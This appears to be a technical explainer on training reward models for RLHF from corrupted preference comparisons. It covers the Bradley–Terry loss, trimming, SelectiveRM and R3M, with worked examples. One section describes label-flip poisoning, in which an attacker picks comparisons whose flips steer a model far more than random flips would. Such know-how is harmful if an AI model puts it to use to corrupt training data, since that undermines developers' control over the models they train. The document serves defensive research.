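# Robust losses and sample selection for training reward models on corrupted comparisons

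## Reward models, comparisons and corruption

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response a single score. Developers train it to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. They use it mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of techniques for fitting a language model to human preferences when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Each training example is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the one the annotator prefers. Some labels are wrong because an annotator misread a response or lost concentration, or because somebody altered the data on purpose. Robust training methods aim to limit the effect of such corrupted comparisons on the reward model, and therefore on the language model trained with it.

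### From comparisons to a policy

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic RLHF recipe in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model, now called the policy, against the reward model. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Current systems combine RLHF with many other training stages.

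The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these probabilities, so comparisons carry information only about differences in reward.

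Training runs this in the other direction. For each comparison, the margin m is the reward model's score for the response labelled preferred minus its score for the other one. The margin is negative when model and label disagree. Under the Bradley–Terry model the observed label has probability σ(m), and the parameters that make all the observed labels most probable are the ones that minimize the average of

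−log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m))

This is the logistic loss. It is close to zero when the model ranks the pair as the label does by a wide margin, and it grows without limit, roughly in proportion to the margin, when the model ranks the pair the other way.

In the last step of the recipe, developers usually maximize the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model, normally the policy's own starting point. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Errors in the reward therefore have an exponential effect on the odds of a response. With β = 0.1, a reward that is 0.2 too high multiplies the odds of that response against any other by about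 seven. The policy thus depends on both the order in which the reward model ranks responses and the reward scale, meaning the size of the differences between rewards.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. It inverts the formula for the best policy, so that the reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt, which leaves the same logistic loss with a margin computed from the policy's own probabilities. DPO needs less computation and no reinforcement learning, which is probably why so much research on corrupted comparisons uses it for experiments. The loss curve is identical in the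 two settings, but DPO has no second stage in which a policy can learn to favour responses that the reward model overrates. Results for DPO are therefore good evidence about the loss but weaker evidence about explicit reward models.

### How hard one comparison pulls

Gradient descent changes the parameters in proportion to the slope of the loss. The slope of the logistic loss with respect to the margin m has size 1 − σ(m), which is the probability the model assigns to the opposite label.

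| Margin m | Probability of the observed label, σ(m) | Loss, log(1 + exp(−m)) | Size of gradient, 1 − σ(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A comparison whose label the model already predicts confidently produces almost no gradient, while one that the model strongly contradicts produces a gradient close to the maximum. This is efficient on clean data because training concentrates on the model's errors, but it gives wrong labels too much influence. Suppose the model has correctly learned that one kind of response beats another by a margin of 4. A correctly labelled pair of that kind then produces a gradient of magnitude 0.018 with respect to the margin, and a pair with the label reversed produces one of magnitude 0.982 in the opposite direction. One wrong label therefore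 offsets about 55 right ones. For a margin of m the ratio is exp(m), so the imbalance grows as the model becomes more confident.

If a fraction ε of the labels on such clear-cut pairs are reversed, the two forces balance when σ(m) = 1 − ε, which gives a margin of m = log((1 − ε)/ε). With 10% of labels reversed, the margin settles at about 2.2 instead of continuing to grow as it would with clean labels. The model still ranks the pairs correctly, but the scale of its rewards is smaller.

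A large loss at a single point in training is not enough to tell whether a comparison is mislabelled or hard. A hard comparison is labelled correctly, but the current model ranks the two responses wrongly or scores them almost equally. It can produce the same negative margin and large gradient as a mislabelled comparison, though in this case the model learns something new from the gradient.

The factor 1 − σ(m) is only part of the update. For a reward model built on a language model, the full gradient is this factor multiplied by the gradient of the reward difference (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025, *When Distance Distracts*). The second factor grows with the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. In the paper's experiments, gradients rose steadily with that distance even among pairs with nearly the same reward difference. On RewardBench, a standard test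 set for reward models, the smallest average gradients came from reasoning pairs, which often differ by a single mistake in otherwise similar text. A wrong label on two very different responses will therefore usually do more damage than one on two similar responses, even at equal margins.

### Three sources of wrong labels

Researchers use "noise" to mean several things that need different remedies. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) separates noise in the responses, such as irrelevant or incoherent text, from noise in the label. Robust methods for reward training mostly deal with label noise. A label can favour the worse response for three reasons.

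**Ordinary randomness.** The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for some disagreement. It predicts that about 38% of labels will favour the worse response when the true margin between two responses is 0.5, and about 12% when it is 2. The logistic loss is the correct loss for labels that arise this way, so for training purposes they are not mistakes. Discarding the labels that favour the worse response would bias the estimate by making the margin look larger than it is.

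In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how far more data can deal with this kind of randomness. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators, so they knew the "true" reward of every response. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They then trained much smaller reward models on increasingly large portions of this set, starting with 600 comparisons. Each small model picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and they recorded how much true reward the picks gained at the best setting. In one version of the data, the response with the higher true reward always won. In the other, they drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. The rate would be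 the same if the true rewards in every pair differed by about 0.7.

With a third of the labels changed, the gain still grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The R² of this fit fell from 0.992 to 0.951 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 0.989 to 0.963 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model with changed labels, log M fitted slightly better than √log M, but the difference was not statistically meaningful. Growth is slow with or without the changed labels, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40%.

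Aouad and colleagues hypothesize that the fit is looser because noise averages out over more samples. They also prove that the same scaling holds under Bradley–Terry noise once M is large enough. In the proof, they compare every response in a set with every other and rank the responses by their share of wins, so random errors shrink as the set grows. In the experiment, each response appeared in only one comparison, so any averaging must have come from the model's parameters, which similar responses and prompts share. The R² values measure how well the predicted shape fits the curve, not how much the noise reduced reward at a given M. Aouad and colleagues did not run the noisy condition on their largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

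**Random flips on top.** The second source is error that the Bradley–Terry model leaves out. *RoDiF* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning robot policies, reserves the word "corrupted" for this kind, such as label flips and annotator mistakes, as opposed to the intrinsic ambiguity that the model captures. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe annotation as two stages. A label first arises with Bradley–Terry probability p, and then something reverses it with probability ε. The probability of observing the original preference becomes

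(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If p is 0.95 and 20% of labels flip, the observed rate is 0.77. A pair with a true rate of 0.77 and no flips would produce the same data, so repeated labels on a single pair cannot distinguish the two cases. Data from many pairs can give evidence of flips, because a uniform flip rate of ε caps the observed rate at 1 − ε, even when one response is obviously better.

As long as the flip rate ε is below one half and the same for every comparison, the response with the higher true reward still wins more than half of the labels, so more data helps here too, though the amount needed grows with ε. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied a DPO loss that corrects for a known flip rate. For a simplified class of policies, and provided the data cover the relevant features well, they bounded the shortfall in reward by a quantity of order 1/(1 − 2ε)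 · √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) is 1.25 at a flip rate of 10% and 5 at 40%. The bound falls as 1/√n, so offsetting a factor of 5 takes 25 times as many comparisons.

Annotators' mistakes are unlikely to be uniform, because long answers tire them and near-equal answers confuse them. Xu and colleagues simulated such mistakes with a noise model that computed a flip probability from features of each comparison, such as response length, and they reversed the label wherever that probability was high enough. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, with ordinary DPO and measured how often it ranked clean test pairs correctly. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, accuracy fell from 68.2% without added flips to 58.6% with 20% of labels flipped and 51.9% with 40%, barely better than guessing. On HH Golden, whose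 pairs are much easier to tell apart, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 83.5% and 58.6% at the same flip rates.

These figures can't be fairly compared with the scaling study's because they measure something different in a different setting. There is still reason to expect content-dependent flips to do more harm than Bradley–Terry randomness at a similar rate. Bradley–Terry errors are concentrated on pairs with nearly equal rewards, where a mistake does little harm, and on every pair an error is less likely than a correct label. Flips tied to a feature such as length can make errors the majority on a whole class of comparisons, and more data of the same kind then reinforces the error.

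**Flips chosen by an adversary.** A poisoned comparison is one that somebody has corrupted to change what the model learns. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) let an attacker choose up to K labels to reverse. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) similarly assumes an adversary who inspects the samples before corrupting a fraction of the labels.

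The choice matters because of how a flip changes the gradient. Before the flip, a comparison pulls towards its preferred response with strength 1 − σ(m). Afterwards, it pulls towards the other response with strength σ(m). The two strengths add up to 1 whatever the model has learned so far. Yang and colleagues express this change as a constant vector for DPO with log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features apart from a normalizing term. Reversing a comparison shifts its gradient by βv, where v is the difference between the features of the two responses. An attacker can therefore work out the effect of each flip on the gradient before training starts. On average, uniform random flips shift the total gradient against the overall direction of the data, so they mostly weaken what the model learns. An attacker can instead pick comparisons whose vectors are long and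 point the same way, which steers the model in a different direction with far fewer flips. The corruption rate ε, the fraction of comparisons that are corrupted, is therefore a poor guide to the damage when an attacker chooses the flips.

### Where a method can act

A method can handle corrupted comparisons in four ways. It can leave the comparisons with the highest loss out of training. It can change the shape of the loss so that a strongly contradicted comparison no longer contributes a nearly maximal gradient. It can keep the logistic loss and weight each comparison separately. Or it can change the label, either by reversing it or by replacing it with a probability between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues instead sort the existing work into three families: selection or reweighting, robust losses, and "noise fitting", which estimates the corruption together with the reward. Noise fitting can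 fit more than one of these four approaches, since an estimated flip probability can lower a comparison's weight or, if it exceeds one half, reverse its label.

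## Fitting only the comparisons the model explains best

The most direct of these approaches is to leave suspicious comparisons out of training. Nobody knows in advance which labels are wrong, so trimmed maximum likelihood estimation chooses the comparisons and the parameters together. Given n comparisons and an assumed corruption rate ε, it looks for the parameters θ and the subset S that together give the highest likelihood, or equivalently the lowest total loss:

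minimize Σ log(1 + exp(−mᵢ(θ))) over θ and S, summing over the comparisons i in S, where S contains (1 − ε)n comparisons

Here mᵢ(θ) is the margin of comparison i under the parameters θ. Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training. When ε is positive, excluded comparisons have no influence, while the rest keep their full logistic gradient, however strongly the model contradicts them. Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, trace the use of such trimming in linear regression back to Legendre, who published his method of least squares in 1805.

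### Ten comparisons, two of them flipped

Suppose ten annotators compare the same two responses, A and B, and nine of them prefer A. The estimated margin is the logarithm of the odds, ln 9 = 2.20. An attacker reverses two of the labels for A, so the count becomes 7 to 3 and the estimate falls to ln(7/3) = 0.85. At that margin, each label for A has a loss of 0.36 and each label for B has a loss of 1.20. Trimming with ε = 0.2 removes the two comparisons with the highest loss, which are two of the three labels for B. This leaves a count of 7 to 1, and the estimate rises to ln 7 = 1.95.

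Trimming repairs most of the damage here even though it does not reliably find the flipped labels. The three labels for B are identical, so an algorithm that breaks ties at random has a one-in-three chance of removing exactly the two flipped ones. The estimate is the same whichever two are removed, because it depends only on how many labels each response has left. It stays below 2.20 because trimming does not restore the two labels that A lost. On the original data, the same rule would have removed the one honest label for B, which is how trimming biases the estimate on clean data. Removing three labels from the corrupted data would leave none for B and make the estimated margin infinite, so it helps to limit the size of the parameters as well.

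### The alternating algorithm

Trying every subset is impossible. There are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to leave 100 comparisons out of 1,000. Each half of the problem is easy on its own, though. For fixed parameters, the best subset consists of the comparisons with the lowest loss, which takes only a sort. For a fixed subset, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, finding the best parameters is ordinary logistic regression, a convex problem in which every local minimum is also a global one. The standard algorithm therefore alternates between the two:

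1. Set all parameters to zero.
2. Compute the loss of every comparison under the current parameters and rank the comparisons by it.
3. Drop the εn comparisons with the highest loss.
4. Refit the parameters on the rest.
5. If the refit lowered the average loss by more than a small threshold η, return to step 2 with all n comparisons eligible again. Otherwise stop.

A comparison that the algorithm drops in one round can return in the next. In the first round every comparison has the same loss, ln 2 = 0.69, so the first subset is arbitrary. This does no harm in the ten-comparison example, because any eight of the ten labels include at least five for A. The labels for B therefore have the highest losses in the second round, and the algorithm drops two of them and settles at 7 to 1.

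Awasthi and colleagues analyse a version that also discards the εn examples whose labels are largest in absolute value before the first round, then keeps (1 − 2ε)n examples in each round. The initial discarding makes sense for outcomes such as counts, where an attacker could enter a value of one million, but it is not useful for comparisons, whose labels take only two values.

Choosing a new subset and refitting can each only lower the loss or leave it unchanged. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the number of rounds is at most of order 1/η. The algorithm may still stop at the wrong answer, because the problem is not convex in the subset and the parameters jointly. Suppose there are six labels for A and four for B, and the algorithm drops three comparisons per round. If the arbitrary first subset omits three labels for A, the remaining count is 3 to 4 and the estimated margin is ln(3/4)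 = −0.29. Labels for A now have the higher loss, so the next round drops three of them again and nothing changes. If the first subset had omitted three labels for B, the algorithm would have settled at 6 to 1 and a margin of 1.79. This second solution has a much lower average loss, 0.41 against 0.68, but the algorithm cannot reach it from the first.

Awasthi and colleagues therefore prove that the algorithm returns an approximate stationary point, which is a weaker guarantee than optimality. At such a point, a small step towards the true parameters would barely improve the likelihood of the currently selected comparisons. Nobody can check this directly because the true parameters are unknown, but it is enough to bound the error.

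### What the theory guarantees for a linear reward

The guarantee covers several generalized linear models, in which the distribution of an outcome depends on a weighted sum of features. The Bradley–Terry model is one of them when the reward is linear. If a response with features φ has reward θ·φ, the margin between two responses is θ·x, where x is the difference between their features. Fitting θ is then logistic regression on x, which is the paper's binomial model with a single trial.

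For that case the theorem bounds the distance between the estimated and true parameters by a constant times

ε log(1/ε)

Ignoring the constant, this is 0.23 at a corruption rate of 10% and 0.046 at 1%. The adversary may inspect all the data and then replace any εn labels. In return the theorem assumes a good deal about everything else:

- The clean labels really follow the model.
- The feature vectors are independent draws from a distribution with mean zero and no heavy tails.
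- The true parameters have bounded size, and ε lies below some small constant that the theorem does not specify.
- The number of comparisons is at least of order d/ε², where d is the number of features.

The last condition is hard to meet for language models. The final layer of a model with about eight billion parameters commonly has d = 4,096 features. At ε = 5%, d/ε² is already about 1.6 million comparisons.

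The proof shows why trimming works even when it keeps some corrupted comparisons and drops some clean ones. If a corrupted comparison survives, its loss cannot exceed that of a clean comparison that the algorithm dropped, because otherwise swapping the two would have given a better subset. Clean data contain few extreme losses, so this limits the influence of the corrupted comparisons that remain. Dropping some clean comparisons does little harm because, with enough well-behaved data, removing any small share barely changes averages such as the mean gradient. Statisticians call this property resilience. The theorem therefore guarantees that the estimated parameters are close to their true values, but not that the dropped comparisons are the corrupted ones.

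More data does not drive this error to zero, because an adversary who controls a fixed share of the labels can always cause an error of order ε, whatever the method. Trimming is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Earlier efficient methods for this family of models had errors of order √ε, or 0.1 at 1% corruption, though they made weaker assumptions about the features. For random flips at a known rate, the bound of Chowdhury and colleagues does shrink as comparisons accumulate.

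Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use the same estimator to learn rewards. Their data are pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, with a label for the preferred one. They fit a linear reward to the feature differences by trimmed maximum likelihood and then train a policy on it, with a bound on how much value the policy loses. Their bound on the reward parameters is, up to constants,

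(ε/ξ) · exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε)))

where δ is the probability that the bound fails and L is a limit on the length of the feature vectors.

The constant ξ measures coverage, or how much the two trajectories in a pair differ along every direction in feature space. The bound requires ξ to be at least 5ε. To see why, suppose that only 3% of comparisons involve responses that differ in whether they cite a source. An attacker who controls 5% of the data can rewrite all the evidence about citations, and no choice of subset will recover it. Where coverage is weaker, Mandal and colleagues keep a set of rewards that explain the data almost as well as the estimate does, rather than claiming that the estimate is close to the true reward.

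The factor exp(2L) arises because the logistic loss has less curvature at large margins. At a margin of 4, the curvature is about one fourteenth of its value at zero, which makes it hard to distinguish a large margin from an even larger one using the data. The factor is about 7 for L = 1 and about 400 for L = 3, so trimming gives weak guarantees on the size of rewards when one response is far better than the other.

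### Why corrupted features need a filter

Everything so far assumes that the attacker changes only labels. Trimming by loss is not enough when the attacker can also write the responses and so control the features. With a linear reward, a comparison's gradient is proportional to the feature difference x, and the attacker can make x arbitrarily long unless the features are bounded.

A corrupted comparison can also have a low loss. Suppose an attacker inserts pairs that differ by 50 units along a direction in which ordinary pairs hardly vary. In the first round these pairs have the same loss as all the others, so the algorithm keeps most of them, and training quickly gives that direction some weight because their feature vectors are long. A weight of 0.1 gives them a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.007. From then on the inserted pairs are among the comparisons the model explains best, and the algorithm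 drops clean ones instead. Awasthi and colleagues note that the likelihood of the label then no longer indicates whether an example is corrupted.

To fix this, they clean the features before looking at the labels. They first whiten the features, rescaling them to have variance 1 in every direction. A filtering algorithm then finds directions where the variance is still too large and removes or downweights the examples responsible. This restores the resilience that the proof requires, and the alternating algorithm then runs on the filtered data with the same error bound as before.

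Whitening requires the covariance of the clean features. Awasthi and colleagues assume it is known. Mandal and colleagues estimate it from a separate third of the data with a method that tolerates corruption, but the number of samples this method needs grows as a power of dᵗ, where d is the number of features and t is around log(1/ε). For 4,096 features and t = 4, dᵗ is about 3 × 10¹⁴. The result shows that robust reward learning is possible in principle when features are corrupted, but the procedure needs far too many samples to run on the internal features of a language model.

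### From a linear reward to a neural one

A neural reward model usually computes its score as a linear function of its last layer. If developers train only that function and freeze the rest of the network, the theorems apply as far as their assumptions hold. Developers usually train the whole network, which differs from the theorems' setting in several ways.

With a large network, the refitting step is no longer convex, so even for a fixed subset there is no guarantee of finding the best parameters. The condition on sample size also fails, because d would be in the billions. More importantly, a network that trains for long enough can memorize wrong labels, bringing the loss of flipped comparisons close to zero. Ranking by loss then cannot separate them from correct ones, so it matters when the ranking takes place. Timing does not matter in this way for logistic regression with far more comparisons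 than features, because it cannot fit every flipped label and its losses remain informative after fitting.

The theorems assume that some linear reward explains the clean data, so a clean comparison is unlikely to have an extreme loss under the right parameters. A real reward model may lack the features needed to predict a correct label, for instance when the preferred response avoids a subtle error in a proof. Such comparisons can have a high loss in every round, but the theorems' assumption excludes this problem. Mandal and colleagues leave non-convex rewards to future work and describe their simulations, in a large grid world with a linear reward, as preliminary. They call a test on fine-tuning large language models interesting but challenging.

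### SelectiveRM: using similar texts as a second opinion

Loss alone cannot distinguish a wrong label from a hard example. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SelectiveRM, a method that also takes into account whether a label agrees with the model's scores for similar texts. The ICML 2026 programme lists the paper with "Feedback" instead of "Preference" in its title.

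SelectiveRM fits pointwise ratings rather than the Bradley–Terry model. Each training example is one prompt with one response and a label for whether the response is good, so there are no margins, and a corrupted example is a single response with the wrong rating. How well the method would work on comparisons is an open question, since it would need a notion of similarity between pairs of responses.

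The method builds on optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost, as when a company ships goods from warehouses to shops. Here the warehouses are the N observed labels and the shops are the model's N predictions. Sending the label of example i to the prediction for example j costs

Cᵢⱼ = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ)

where zᵢ is an embedding of the text of example i (a vector that represents its meaning), rᵢ is the observed label, r̂ⱼ is the predicted rating, and ℓ is the loss between them. A cheap match needs both similar texts and a prediction that agrees with the label. The embeddings stay fixed throughout training.

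Ordinary optimal transport matches every label to predictions, including the wrong labels. SelectiveRM uses partial transport, which matches only a share κ of the total weight. Each label can send at most 1/N, each prediction can receive at most 1/N, and the amounts must add up to κ. Within these limits, the solver minimizes the total discrepancy between matched labels and predictions, leaving the labels that fit worst unmatched. The model then takes a gradient step on the loss of the matched pairs, weighted by the amount sent, and the solver computes a new matching. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus an estimate of the share of wrong labels.

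If each label could be matched only with the prediction for its own response, SelectiveRM would be exactly trimming with ε = 1 − κ. But it also allows matches between different responses, which can make the model worse. Suppose two nearly identical responses have a squared distance of 0.05. The first is labeled "good" (1) and has a predicted rating of 0.2, and the second is labeled "bad" (0) and has a predicted rating of 0.8. Matching each label with its own prediction gives a logistic loss of 1.61 per response. Swapping the labels gives a total of only 0.27 per response, including the distance, so the solver swaps them, and training then pushes the score of the good response further down. In a set of comparisons, the method would be teaching the model to get a hard comparison wrong. How often this happens depends on the scale of the embeddings, because the method adds the distance and the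 loss without a weight. If typical distances are much larger than typical losses, almost every label stays with its own response and SelectiveRM reduces to trimming.

Pan and colleagues also prove a bound on the risk, meaning the average loss against the true ratings:

risk on the matched examples ≤ transport cost + noise remaining among the matched examples

The proof bounds the gap between the prediction for example i and its true rating in three steps. The first step is from the prediction for i to the prediction for example j, which is close if the texts are similar and the model is smooth. The second is from the prediction for j to the observed label of i, and the transport cost already includes this difference. The third, from the observed label to the true rating, adds nothing if the label is right and at most the maximum of the loss if it is wrong.

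This bound covers only the examples that the method keeps, so a model could do badly on all the discarded examples and still satisfy it. The claim that the kept examples contain much less noise rests on the assumption that wrong labels disagree with their neighbours, not on the proof. The proof requires a loss that is symmetric and bounded and obeys the triangle inequality, but the implementation uses binary cross-entropy, the logistic loss for single labels, which has none of these properties.

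### How SelectiveRM performed

The experiments use three public datasets. HelpSteer has human ratings of helpfulness, UltraFeedback has ratings by a language model, and PKU-SafeRLHF has ratings of the severity of harm in a response. Pan and colleagues turned each rating into a binary label by splitting at a threshold, which they describe as the mean in one place and the median in another. In the main experiment they flipped 20% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. The chance of a flip depended only on the label, whereas the paper is motivated by noise that varies with the content of each response, so the experiments largely don't test its central claim.

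For each method they trained a small three-layer network on frozen embeddings from an existing reward model based on Llama 3. Those embeddings probably already separate good responses from bad ones fairly well, which helps any method that relies on neighbours. The baselines included co-teaching, in which two models select low-loss examples for each other. They also included Robust DivideMix, a later variant of DivideMix, but not the original, which uses the losses to split the data into probably clean and probably mislabelled examples. The table gives R², the share of the variance in the test labels that the predictions explain.

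| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| Robust DivideMix | 0.263 | 0.451 | 0.731 |
| ILDE (best baseline) | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

SelectiveRM has the highest R² on all three datasets. It is far ahead of co-teaching but only slightly ahead of ILDE, which replaces each hard label with an estimated distribution over labels. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so the 0.005 lead on UltraFeedback may be due to chance. In further runs, SelectiveRM's R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.376 to 0.308 as the flip rate rose from 5% to 20%, but those runs had no baselines.

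A larger problem is that R² and squared error depend on both the order of the predictions and their scale. A model that learned the noisy labels perfectly would predict 0.8 for every good response and 0.2 for every bad one, because those are the shares of positive labels in its training data. It would rank every good response above every bad one and still have a mean squared error of 0.04. SelectiveRM's advantage over ordinary training is smaller than that on every dataset: 0.020 on HelpSteer, 0.013 on UltraFeedback and 0.032 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The method may well rank responses better, but these figures would look much the same if it had only restored the scale.

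Another experiment gives weak evidence that SelectiveRM ranks responses better than the ordinary reward model. Pan and colleagues trained policies with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that standardizes rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt, so a uniform change of scale cancels out. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, 72.7% of its responses to the harmful requests in the HarmBench test were safe with the ordinary reward model, compared with 74.5% with SelectiveRM.

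The solver works on one batch of training examples at a time, and results improved as the batch size grew from 64 to 512. This is probably because the share of wrong labels varies less in larger batches, so a fixed quota fits them better. With 20% of labels flipped, a batch of 64 contains about 13 wrong labels, give or take 3, while a batch of 512 contains about 102, give or take 9. However, each batch of 512 requires a cost matrix with about 262,000 entries.

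When Pan and colleagues removed the method's components one at a time, leaving examples out proved to contribute more than comparing them with their neighbours. Without the embedding distance, partial transport still reached an R² of 0.279 on HelpSteer, 0.450 on UltraFeedback and 0.751 on PKU-SafeRLHF, achieving between 83% and 87% of the full method's improvement over ordinary training. Keeping the distance but matching all the data gave 0.259, 0.413 and 0.710.

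As the paper describes the variant without the distance, the loss for a match depends only on a label and a prediction. Shuffling the labels among the responses would then leave the objective unchanged, and the model could not learn which responses are good. The model clearly did learn, so the implementation probably kept each label tied to its own response. If so, the variant is ordinary trimming, and trimming accounts for most of SelectiveRM's gain.

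## Losses that limit the influence of contradicted comparisons

Trimming either removes a comparison from training or keeps its full logistic gradient. Changing the shape of the loss can instead keep every comparison in the training set while limiting the influence of labels that the model strongly contradicts.

### R3M: an offset for every comparison

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong et al., 2024) introduced R3M (robust reward modeling for RLHF), which assumes that most labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and a few are outliers. R3M adds a separate offset δ to each comparison's margin m, so that the observed label has probability σ(m + δ). A large enough offset makes any label probable, so the reward does not have to change to fit an outlier.

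Free offsets could explain every label and leave the reward model with nothing to learn. R3M therefore adds a penalty of λ|δ|, where λ lies between 0 and 1. This is an L1 penalty, the kind that the lasso uses in regression to set most coefficients to exactly zero. The loss for one comparison becomes

log(1 + exp(−(m + δ))) + λ|δ|

For a given margin, the best offset has a simple formula. Raising δ slightly lowers the first term at a rate of 1 − σ(m + δ) and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. If 1 − σ(m) is no larger than λ to begin with, an offset costs more than it saves, so the best δ is zero. Otherwise δ should grow until the two rates are equal, which happens at m + δ = log((1 − λ)/λ). A negative offset would increase both terms. Hence

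δ = max(0, log((1 − λ)/λ) − m)

Substituting this back into the loss gives a gradient with respect to the margin of size

min(1 − σ(m), λ)

As the margin m falls, the gradient has the same magnitude as that of the ordinary logistic loss until it reaches λ, then stays at λ. Below the threshold c = log((1 − λ)/λ), the loss is a straight line, −log(1 − λ) + λ(c − m). It resembles the Huber loss in regression, which also grows linearly for large errors. R3M thus caps the influence of a comparison, but not its loss. With λ = 0.1, a comparison with a margin of −3 has a loss of 0.62, compared with 3.05 under the logistic loss, and one with a margin of −100 has a loss of 10.3.

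R3M computes the offsets for the current batch, then takes a gradient step on the reward model with the offsets fixed. This is exactly a gradient step on the capped loss, so R3M doesn't need to store the offsets and adds negligible computation.

The value of λ determines which comparisons get an offset. With λ = 0.75, the margin threshold is −1.10, so only comparisons that the model clearly ranks against their labels get one. With λ = 0.1, the threshold is 2.20, so a comparison gets an offset whenever the model gives its label less than 90% probability. That includes many comparisons the model ranks in agreement with their labels, and it includes all comparisons at the start of training, when margins are near zero. A positive offset is therefore weak evidence of a wrong label. It appears exactly when the logistic loss exceeds −log(1 − λ), so it provides no information beyond the loss itself.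 Bukharin and colleagues tuned λ separately for each robot-control setting and selected values ranging from 0.1 to 0.9.

Capping the gradient also changes the reward scale. In the earlier example of ten labels, an attack turned a split of 9 to 1 into 7 to 3, and the logistic margin fell from 2.20 to 0.85. Under R3M with λ = 0.1, the three labels for B each contribute a gradient of magnitude 0.1. The seven labels for A balance them when 7(1 − σ(m)) = 0.3, which gives a margin m of 3.11, well above the original 2.20. With λ = 0.5, the margin is 1.30. A λ of about 0.23 would restore the original margin, but the ten labels alone give no way to identify that value.

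The distortion is largest for close pairs. With λ = 0.1, a split of 51 labels to 49 produces a margin of 2.24, compared with 0.04 under the logistic loss. Any pair with a majority gets a margin above the threshold of 2.20, because below it every label contributes a gradient of the same size, so the majority's labels push the margin up. A small λ therefore makes the reward model close to a majority vote, and a policy trained on it would treat a near tie as a strong preference.

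### What R3M's recovery theorem covers

Bukharin and colleagues support the method with a theorem for a simplified setting. There are finitely many prompts and responses, and each prompt–response pair has a separate reward to estimate, d rewards in all. Of the n comparisons, s have a nonzero true offset δ*. The rewards and the true offsets both have bounded size. With high probability,

average squared error of the margins + (1/n) Σ (δ̂ᵢ − δᵢ*)² ≤ (4/γ²) · (4s/n + C₀d/n)

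where δ̂ᵢ are the estimated offsets and C₀ is a constant. The number γ measures the least curvature that the logistic loss can have within the bounds.

If s stays fixed or grows more slowly than n, the right-hand side goes to zero as data accumulate. When s is no larger than d, the corrupted comparisons do not change the order of the error. If a constant fraction ε of the comparisons is corrupted, however, s = εn and the first term equals 4ε for any dataset size, so the margins could be off by an amount of order √ε. Awasthi and colleagues obtained the smaller order ε log(1/ε) for trimming, though under different assumptions about the features.

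The constants are also large. If no margin plus offset exceeds 3 in size, γ is 0.045 and 4/γ² is about 1,960. With 1% of comparisons corrupted, the bound on the average squared error is at least 78, but the squared error can never exceed 36, because two margins between −3 and 3 differ by at most 6.

A more basic problem is that the penalty, as weighted in the theorem, makes every estimated offset zero. The theorem's objective averages the logistic loss over all n comparisons but sums the penalties, with λ = 1/n. Multiplying the objective by n gives each comparison's loss a weight of 1 and its penalty a weight of nλ = 1. An offset lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − σ(m + δ), which is always below 1, so a nonzero offset always increases the penalty more than it reduces the loss. The closed-form solution is consistent with this, since log((1 − λ)/λ) falls to minus infinity as the weight per comparison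 approaches 1.

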